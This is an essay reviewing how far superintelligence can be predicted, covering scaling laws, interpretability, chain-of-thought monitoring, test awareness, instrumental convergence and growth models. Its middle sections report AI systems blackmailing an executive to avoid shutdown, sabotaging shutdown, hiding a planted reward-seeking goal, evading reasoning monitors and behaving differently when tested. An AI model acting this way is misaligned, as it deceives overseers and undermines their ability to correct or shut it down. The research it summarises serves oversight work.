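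The two results are compatible because a law can hold for twelve well-made benchmarks under one company's training method and fail when the data or the task changes. The 2025 critique allows that better techniques might overcome the difficulty, and there has been some progress. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many open models and used it to extrapolate accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

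That is impressive, but all 66 tasks already had tests and models that had taken them. People worried about superintelligence want to know about abilities no system has yet shown. Training also continues after the stage the scaling laws describe, and this later training can bring out very different abilities in models that used similar amounts of computation. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates the upper end of what models achieve with a given amount of computation, which is probably the more useful number for risk planning.

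Examining a model's internal workings during training might give earlier warning of new capabilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that tracks the previous token. The order in which the models formed this component almost exactly matched the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the training run. The loss gave the same ranking but only 50 steps of warning.

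Howe then tried a case in which the simpler component was useful by itself and something prevented induction from developing. The warning sign gave false alarms in all ten models, while a rule that also checked for the rest of the mechanism gave none. This is a single-author preprint about tiny models, and the method requires knowing beforehand which components a skill depends on, which nobody knows for most of the abilities that people worry about.

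### Finding a representation and changing it

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use in working out an answer but never write down. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". If it uses the concept of a spider to reach that answer, its internal numbers should contain some trace of the concept, even though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

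A language model processes text in layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer reads and updates, and the final version determines the next token. The team wanted to know what the numbers in a middle layer tend to make the model output, now or later. They measured how a tiny change at layer ℓ shifts the numbers in the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to remove the peculiarities of any one prompt. The average is a Jacobian matrix, *J*ℓ.

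The "Jacobian lens" then turns the numbers in a middle layer into a ranked list of words:

lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ))

*J*ℓ replaces all the remaining layers, and norm rescales the result. *W* is the model's own table for turning final numbers into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On the web-spinning prompt, "spider" appeared in the middle layers.

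Finding a pattern inside a model proves little by itself, because the model may not be using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a reading to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. To test whether the model was using the "spider" pattern, the researchers replaced it with an equally strong "ant" pattern and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8, the number of legs on a spider, to 6, the number on an ant.

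They repeated the swap on 50 prompts of this kind, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than the number swap, which suggests that the "spider" pattern does not simply contain a bit of "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

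Gurnee and colleagues also built patterns for the hidden concepts by a different method and split each pattern into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the part the lens can express redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part made up only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation. Swapping the rest redirected the answer in 28% of prompts, and in only 6% when they stopped the rest from influencing the part the lens can read.

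The method also showed when a reading is irrelevant to a task. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in every case, but the model did not depend on it to continue the text.

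This seriously limits the lens's usefulness for catching misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become as automatic as writing Spanish, and they do not claim that reading these patterns is enough for monitoring. The lens can also identify only concepts with single-token names, and some of its lists make no sense.

The method did detect a goal that other researchers had planted in a model. They had trained the model to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal patterns even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never in those of an ordinary model. But the team using the method knew which words to count because they knew what had been planted. An auditor of a new system would have to notice the suspicious words among thousands of harmless ones.

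Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He accepts the central findings but expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses to test in other ways.

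### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of internal numbers, and it helps the model solve hard problems. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns that the lens reads, the model's results on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write down its steps. A model that has to write out steps to reach an answer will leave at least part of its reasoning in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as a real opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave, but they warn that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that developers could easily lose the opportunity.

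A model's written reasoning may leave out what most influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These figures may understate how faithful the reasoning is, because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava applied other measures in 2026, and for some models more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful.

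Reading a model's reasoning can make an overseer worse at catching violations, perhaps because a plausible explanation reassures a reader who should be checking what happened. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one OpenAI model checked the records of another for violations. According to Exame, it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published how many records this covered or why the checker missed more with the reasoning, and in other experiments the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

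The outlook for this kind of evidence worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stressed that these tests were mostly artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But it also called for ways of checking models that do not rely on the written reasoning.

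In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. It based this on two measures that it describes as imperfect: how much a model can do without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from its own testing that are consistent with this prediction.

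A superintelligence's reasoning might be unreadable partly because its makers chose a design that was cheaper to run, and not only because of its greater intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each written word. Some safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

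### Systems that recognise tests

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they may then behave differently than they would in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. According to Exame, OpenAI looked at how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real use that OpenAI examined.

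A model may also detect a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of each of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. Every classifier scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given a random test prompt and a random real prompt, the classifier rates the test prompt as more likely to be a test 70% of the time.

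To test whether this recognition changes behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

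Nanda suspects that the suppression worked partly by stopping the model from writing words like "test" that would have influenced what it wrote next, but he still expects some real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites another study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The size of the problem therefore remains uncertain, but one outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

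### Readings, behaviour and the world

Interpretability research supports the claim that we know minds only by their effects, but just in its mildest form, which counts a model's answers as effects. Researchers trusted the "spider" reading because a swap changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. That answer was an effect of the model, but it didn't change anyone's life.

Once the lens's readings have been checked, they are also useful before any effect has happened, just as a thermometer calibrated at known temperatures can measure an unknown one. For example, the lens can show a concept before the model has written a word. It is harder to know whether the calibration still holds for a much more capable system. A lens that reads out single words may fail on a superintelligence whose most important concepts have no names in any human language.

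Even an accurate reading of a system's internal workings may not predict what it will do. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" appeared in the lens as the model read the executive's emails. The model had detected the opportunity for blackmail, but in its normal state it never attempted it.

Outcomes are even harder to predict from a model's weights than its behaviour is, because they also depend on how people respond. The weights can't show whether an executive who received a threatening email from the model would give in, call the police or never open it. Even the model's own behaviour might not be quick to predict from the weights, if its computation is irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to running it.

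### Who can look inside

Developers hold most of this evidence. Anthropic's researchers could edit Claude's internal patterns because their company has the weights. Anthropic has published its code and a demonstration on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude. Nanda reproduced the main findings on one open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed the underlying matrices for four others, each with about 2 to 14 billion weights. Competent outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from a system's files, at least when the system is fairly small.

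The model with the planted goal offers a more direct comparison, because teams with different access looked for the same hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues, who created the model in 2025, asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. Four teams are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

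Government evaluators have some access, but with restrictions. AISI tests models before release, but Exame reports that for a time OpenAI let it process the full written reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI complained that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so an evaluator who has to use one OpenAI model to check another may miss the same problems OpenAI missed.

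## What physical law, goals and incentives allow us to predict

We cannot examine a superintelligence that does not exist yet, and we may never be able to follow its reasoning. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we could still predict some of its behaviour. He describes three ways to do this, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

If programmers can give a system a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. We could predict this even before anyone builds the system, if we knew who would build it and what they wanted. A mind copied from a human brain might keep the person's motives even after engineers enhanced it, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. We can also make some predictions without knowing an agent's final goals,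 based on what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental reasons. Staying in existence, for example, helps with nearly any goal, so we might expect many agents to try to do it.

Predicting behavior from design is less promising than it was when programmers wrote goals into chess programs, because developers now train most systems and can't be sure what goals result. Predicting it from inheritance requires a copied brain, which nobody has made. Only convergent reasons allow prediction without knowledge of the final goal, so much of the debate has been about them. Some things are also impossible for any agent, whatever its goals, and we can be more certain about these.

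### What no agent can do

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Michael Nielsen suggested that we could at least rule out some futures. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that nobody can. Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a superintelligence on Earth couldn't get a warning to a colony on Mars in two minutes, however intelligent it was.

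Mathematics also rules some things out. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what an enormous circuit outputs from a short description of the circuit. For an ordinary computer, the time needed for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. If each extra bit of description doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could only handle descriptions about 20 bits longer. Nielsen said that quantum computers could not solve the problem efficiently either, which is plausible but unproven.

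We may discover further limits before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only facts known since the 1920s.

These exclusions still leave a superintelligence much freedom. A problem that is intractable in its hardest cases can be easy in the cases that matter to an agent, and an agent that can't use one method may find another. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. That still looks right, but it rules out only chemical methods, and physicists at CERN have turned minute amounts of lead into gold with a particle accelerator.

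### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision.

Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days. An initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/1.5) after *t* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a certain size. If we make the initial measurements *k* times better, the error takes longer to reach that size, by

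1.5 × log₂ *k* days

If our measurements were a million times better, log₂ *k* would be about 19.9, and we would gain about 30 days. Another millionfold improvement would add only about 30 more days.

The doubling time of 1.5 days is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of work from the 1960s, describes how researchers came to link the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a doubling time of five days. With that doubling time, the millionfold improvement would extend forecasts by about 100 days.

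But the formula also overestimates how far ahead we can forecast, because it assumes that errors of all sizes double equally fast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster. Suppose a forecast is good for 7 days and we halve the size of the smallest features we can observe. If errors at the new scale double twice as fast, we gain 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on, so the forecast never reaches 14 days however many times we repeat this.

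The best weather forecasts were useful for up to about 10 days when Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues wrote about them, compared with 7 days three decades earlier. In the team's simulations, the limit was around two weeks even with perfect models, according to Penn State. Longer forecasts may be possible according to the review of the 1960s work, so the exact limit is open to dispute. Still, we can be fairly confident that a superintelligence could not tell us in June whether it will rain in Oxford on Christmas Day, unless it could control the weather.

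It could still tell us how often it rains there in December, since people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict any particular event. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

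Readers of the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that an agent often doesn't need to predict a chaotic system. People deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever happens, and a good pinball player keeps the ball in places where it is easy to control. Another reader pointed out that humans already manipulate one another successfully. A more hopeful reply was that steering a chaotic system takes repeated intervention, so someone who cut off contact with a manipulative AI might recover. This would help only if the person knew they needed to get away and was able to.

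In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His evidence includes a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. If some humans can forecast three times as far ahead as others with the same kind of brain, an AI that could consider many more possibilities at once might forecast further still.

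We can't tell from the comparison how much further. Sotala also quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. Sotala answers that a superintelligence wouldn't need a master plan for the century. A strong chess player can't work out a winning line from the first move either, but wins by responding better to each position.

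Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that an AI could take over the world only if it could rapidly improve its predictions by modifying itself, and that its ability to do this has important limits. One possible limit is that better software doesn't provide new data. Sotala replies that an AI could learn a lot from existing videos, messages and scientific papers by predicting what comes next and checking its predictions. He concedes that physics would probably require new experiments. An AI might therefore improve quickly in mathematics and slowly in biology, but neither argument shows that its abilities would stop near ours.

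### Means that serve almost any goal

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

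Suppose an agent's only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. If someone switches it off, it will calculate no more digits. If someone changes its goal to counting grains of sand, it will stop working on π. So it has a reason to prevent both, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. More computers would let it calculate faster.

Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it, or because part of a goal took up too much memory and would hardly ever matter. Yampolskiy is less cautious and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

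Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple version, an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. If we assign values to the four states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. The general theorem covers environments with a suitable symmetry, in which one choice keeps open every option that another does, or an equivalent one, and possibly more. For most goals, the choice that keeps more options open is then at least as good as the other.

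The result assumes that agents always make the best possible choice and that their goals are random, and neither is true of trained systems. The three-quarters figure also depends on treating "switched off" as a single outcome and on the agent caring only about the final state.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that much of the thesis is wrong even if we accept random goals. He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to get it, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, suppose a superintelligence called Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no reason to acquire more computing power first, because that would delay the milk.

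Gallow then asks what Sia would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He models this by choosing at random how much she values each way the world could turn out. Between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, some options can be more likely than others to be her favourite. Suppose options A and B each lead to a known outcome, while C is a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of C is an average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be very high or very low, and her favourite option is usually one with a high value. If the values are drawn from a normal distribution, Sia chooses C about 30% of the time, and A and B about 35% each.

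That bias is real but weak. Even if C could lead to any of a hundred outcomes with equal probability, Sia would choose it about 25% of the time. Gallow proves that in a realistic choice among three options, none can be less likely to be chosen than that. When Sia makes several choices in a row, he finds two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards options that leave her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

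Gallow's conclusion depends on the odd assumption that Sia's desire for each outcome is random and independent of her desires for all the others. She might then love a world with a million digits of π and hate one with a million and one. People usually give machines more orderly goals. An agent that wants as many digits as possible would benefit from more time and more computers. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to agents with open-ended, long-term goals than to agents with a limited task such as delivering milk. The theorems don't show which kind of agent people will build. An article on Bostrom from the IEET, a think tank, calls such AIs "slightly more predictable", which seems about right.

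### What AI systems have done so far

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and much more often without that instruction. This looks like instrumental convergence, since a model that is switched off can't finish the problems.

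Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models stopped resisting in their tests. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. Confusion probably explains some of the sabotage, but perhaps not all of it.

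The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fit the thesis in part. They sought information and access, which are useful for many goals. But they were ready to take on one another's goals, which we would not expect of agents that protect their own. It's hard to know how much this counts against Bostrom, because his argument concerns final goals and the agents may have exchanged only intermediate ones. In Anthropic's staged scenario, Claude sometimes tried blackmail when it faced shutdown, but only after the researchers suppressed its recognition that the scenario was fictional.

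None of this shows that agents with very different goals come to seek the same things. These models learned from human writing, which contains many people who try to stay alive and many fictional robots that refuse to be switched off, so a model might resist shutdown by imitation. Most of the models were also trying to complete a task. Researchers could test the thesis properly by training systems to pursue many unrelated goals and checking whether they all begin to seek the same things. Even then, the result might not hold for a superintelligence, which could be much better at noticing whether resistance would help or hurt its goals.

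### Bostrom's tracks

In 1998, Bostrom proposed the far more ambitious track hypothesis. He expected those who govern the world after superintelligence, whether machines or enhanced people, to have technology powerful enough to shape the world according to their values. Each plausible set of values defines a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those values favour. Once events are on the track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. If he is right, we could predict where the world will settle by knowing only whose values prevail.

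If the hypothesis is true, we could predict the distant future more easily than the near future. We might not know what a superintelligence would do next year, but we could expect it to settle other star systems eventually, because most things an agent might want to maximise require matter and energy.

But a small error about a superintelligence's values could lead to a very large error about what happens to people. Suppose one superintelligence wants as much pleasure as possible, and another wants as much *human* pleasure as possible. Both might spread through the galaxy, but the first might replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. A forecaster who knew only that the superintelligence valued pleasure could predict the expansion correctly and still be wrong about whether any humans took part.

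In 1998 Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. That now looks optimistic. In his 2012 paper he stressed that even if almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, it may not be easy to give a machine the goal we want. The hypothesis also depends on one set of values prevailing and remaining stable. Two powers with different values might divide the stars, reach a compromise that neither likes, or destroy each other.

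Bostrom also saw that knowing a superintelligence's values wouldn't let us predict everything. It might be very hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would maximise pleasure, and people might be unable to imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like.

### When several agents compete

Bostrom thought that if several independent agents compete, we could predict some of their behaviour from economic rationality. Suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne in one city and $12,000 in another, and transport costs $500 a tonne. Because money helps with almost any goal, an agent has a reason to buy copper in the first city and sell it in the second. As more agents do this, the price gap should shrink to about $500. We can predict this without knowing whether the agents want paperclips or digits of π, and they would probably close the gap faster than human traders.

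The prediction holds only if the agents buy copper rather than steal it. Humans mostly trade because theft is risky and courts enforce contracts. An agent far stronger than its neighbours might gain more by taking what it wants than by trading. Its behaviour would still be economically rational, but the markets would no longer exist.

Competition can also push agents towards results that none of them wants. Suppose two agents can each develop a dangerous technology carefully or race ahead. If both are careful, each gains 3. If both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Each gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had been careful.

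However, Bostrom suggests that advanced agents could change their own goals and let others verify the change. Two rivals could each make keeping promises a final goal, then agree to be careful. Whether superintelligent rivals would race or cooperate therefore depends on how well they can inspect each other, which we can't predict from their rationality alone. If they did cooperate, they might also find it easy to cooperate against us.

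### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that we can't predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it.

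Popper's argument applies especially strongly to superintelligence, since many people expect it to make discoveries much faster than we do. It also applies to the superintelligence itself, since Popper argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The argument doesn't depend on one mind being superior to another, so it doesn't support the idea that prediction stops at a certain level of intelligence.

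Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's claim that a certain policy will have a certain effect under certain conditions. We can also predict, without knowing the solution to a problem, that someone will solve it. Some predictions hardly depend on new knowledge. An actuary in 1900 could have predicted, without foreseeing penicillin, that everyone then alive would be dead by 2030, but would probably have badly underestimated how many of the next generation's children would survive to adulthood. Popper's argument mainly weakens predictions that depend on new knowledge, like the one about children, and these are closer to what people want to know about their lives.

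### The tenth century and the twentieth

Cognitive uncontainability, the ability to succeed by strategies that nobody imagined, has a strong form, which Arbital describes and Yampolskiy quotes. In this form, the agent knows facts that we don't, so we could fail to recognise that its strategy would succeed even if we saw it beforehand.

One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although the two groups were biologically the same. A tenth-century general trying to list every way an enemy could coordinate two armies a hundred miles apart might have included riders, beacons and pigeons, but not radio. Without an explanation, a radio set would have looked to the general like a useless box. A superintelligence might differ from us by much more than the difference in education between those two groups.

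The general could still have correctly predicted that twentieth-century armies would need food and water and would want to know where the enemy was, and that governments would go to great lengths to avoid being overthrown. The general would have been wrong mainly about means, such as how fast a message could travel or how many people one weapon could kill. The comparison therefore gives more reason to doubt predictions about what an agent can't do than predictions about what it will need.

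Nielsen's exclusions seem safer than the false beliefs that tenth-century scholars held confidently, because physicists have tested relativity far more thoroughly than anyone in the tenth century tested anything. New theories also usually preserve the successful predictions of old ones. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, for example. Arbital adds weak evidence from the apparent absence of aliens, since it would be harder to explain why none have arrived if they could travel faster than light. So exclusions look fairly safe only where people have tested the rules thoroughly. Arbital's example of an unsafe field is human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Psychology would probably also be more useful than faster-than-light travel to a superintelligence pursuing its goals.

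### Two futures that fit the same predictions

A century after the first superintelligence, people might be living long and free lives, or there might be no people. In both cases, signals travel no faster than light, nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, and the superintelligence has secured a supply of energy and protected itself from interference. If several superintelligences trade with one another, copper costs about the same everywhere.

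A prediction can be almost certain and still not help us tell which of these worlds to expect. Suppose we consider the two equally likely, and a superintelligence has a 95% chance of securing its energy supply in either. If we then learn that it has done so, the odds are still even.

Instrumental convergence is attractive to forecasters because they can use it without knowing an agent's final goal, but they can't work out from it how people will fare unless they know that goal. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gallow quotes, that even an agent interested only in π might see humans as a threat, and that humans certainly consist of useful matter. A strong desire for resources would make the empty world more likely if the agent had no interest in people, but it might make people very rich if the agent wanted them to flourish.

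## From what AI can do to what it does to people's lives

We can infer little about how people will fare from physical limits and instrumental goals, so some forecasters start with AI's effects on society. They ask when AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They leave open what kind of system will do it, so they don't have to define intelligence. But they may not know that the change has happened until long after it began, and they may never agree on what caused it.

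### Choosing effects as the target

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its consequences because he was choosing causes for a funder. He wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and cared much less about whether a machine was conscious.

Confirmation comes late under his longer definition, which includes AI that could develop, without human help, a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with being the main driver of such a transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the last such transition, the industrial revolution, from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, and report that scholars still don't agree on how much even the steam engine contributed. Clusters of technologies and other changes in society seem to have produced it together. If historians can't settle this after more than 150 years, we shouldn't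 expect them to agree quickly on how much AI contributed to an upheaval that coincided with, say, a war.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to clarify the target by splitting it into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI could change most areas, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI could match the agricultural or industrial revolution. They write "could" because nobody can be certain in advance what effects a system will have. That is sensible, but it means we have to judge what a system can do, and a definition by consequences was supposed to avoid that judgment.

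Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead counted AI as transformative if it made gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20–30% a year (reported in Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Statisticians could measure whether growth had reached that level, but they would have to be careful about recoveries. An economy that falls from 100 to 70 and climbs back to 100 has grown by 43%, yet it produces no more than it did before the fall. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, therefore count only output more than 30% above the highest of any earlier year.

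A growth test can still miss the most important effects of AI. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, the economy might still grow at an ordinary 2% a year, and if AI killed everyone, there would be no growth to measure.

### From a working system to a longer life

Suppose a company trains a model that reads chest X-rays better than any radiologist. Before the model changes anyone's life, the company has to deploy it, which may require a regulator's approval. Hospitals then have to adopt it, and radiologists have to use its readings rather than ignore them.

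Even if a hospital uses AI to read X-rays in a second instead of a day, patients may gain little until the hospital reorganises its work. The faster reading hardly matters to a patient who still waits three weeks for an appointment to discuss the result. Once hospitals have changed their schedules, their output, measured as the number of people they diagnose, may rise. That doesn't necessarily improve patients' welfare, because an earlier diagnosis lengthens a life only if doctors have a treatment that works better when they start it early.

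Each step can fail or take years, and a forecaster who predicts the model's accuracy correctly may still be wrong about every step. If approval takes two years, purchasing another two and reorganisation another five, a model that is ready today will start to help most patients in nine years, and a model twice as accurate would not necessarily reach them sooner.

### The slowest step

People call the mathematics of such delays Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. It applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a share *s* of the time goes on steps that become *k* times faster, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

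1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

In a 100-day project, AI might take over steps that used to fill 90 of the days. If those steps become ten times faster, they take 9 days and the project takes 19, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. If they become instantaneous, the project takes 10 days, which is ten times faster. A more intelligent system can't improve on that unless it also shortens the other 10 days.

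Discovering the lung drug rentosertib took about 18 months of a project that Insilico expects to last around eleven years. If discovery had taken no time, the drug would reach patients only about 1.16 times as fast.

However, Amdahl's law can mislead us about a whole economy, because people and machines freed from one task can move to another. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which every task contributes to output and a shortage in one holds back the rest, by an amount that depends on a parameter ρ. With ρ = −1, output is the harmonic mean of the resources devoted to each task, which behaves as Amdahl's law does. If AI automates 90% of tasks so that they need no resources, and each remaining task keeps its old resources, output rises tenfold. But if the freed resources move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times the resources, and output rises another tenfold, to 100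 times the original. In general, if a fraction *f* of tasks can't be automated, output rises by a factor of *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ). For *f* = 0.1, that factor is 100 when ρ = −1 and about 32 when ρ = −2, where shortages hurt more.

Such a large factor depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI only added nine times the present resources to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. The freed resources also have to be useful elsewhere, and a redundant programmer can't readily work as a nurse. They consider this the weakest of their arguments for very fast growth.

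The two calculations also measure different things. Thousands of extra doctors could run many more drug trials at once, but they couldn't finish a 52-week trial in a day. People might therefore get far more new drugs each year and still wait nearly as long as before for any particular one.

### The case for explosive growth

An economy that grows a hundredfold in ten years grows about 58% a year, but if the same increase takes fifty years, the rate is less than 10%. Economists who write about AI usually call growth above 30% a year "explosive." Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) explains that the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at the recent growth rate of about 3%, and would double every two or three years at 30%.

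Davidson's case starts with historical data in which economic growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Growth may have sped up because of a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, from about 1880, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would pay for more AI systems and restore the loop.

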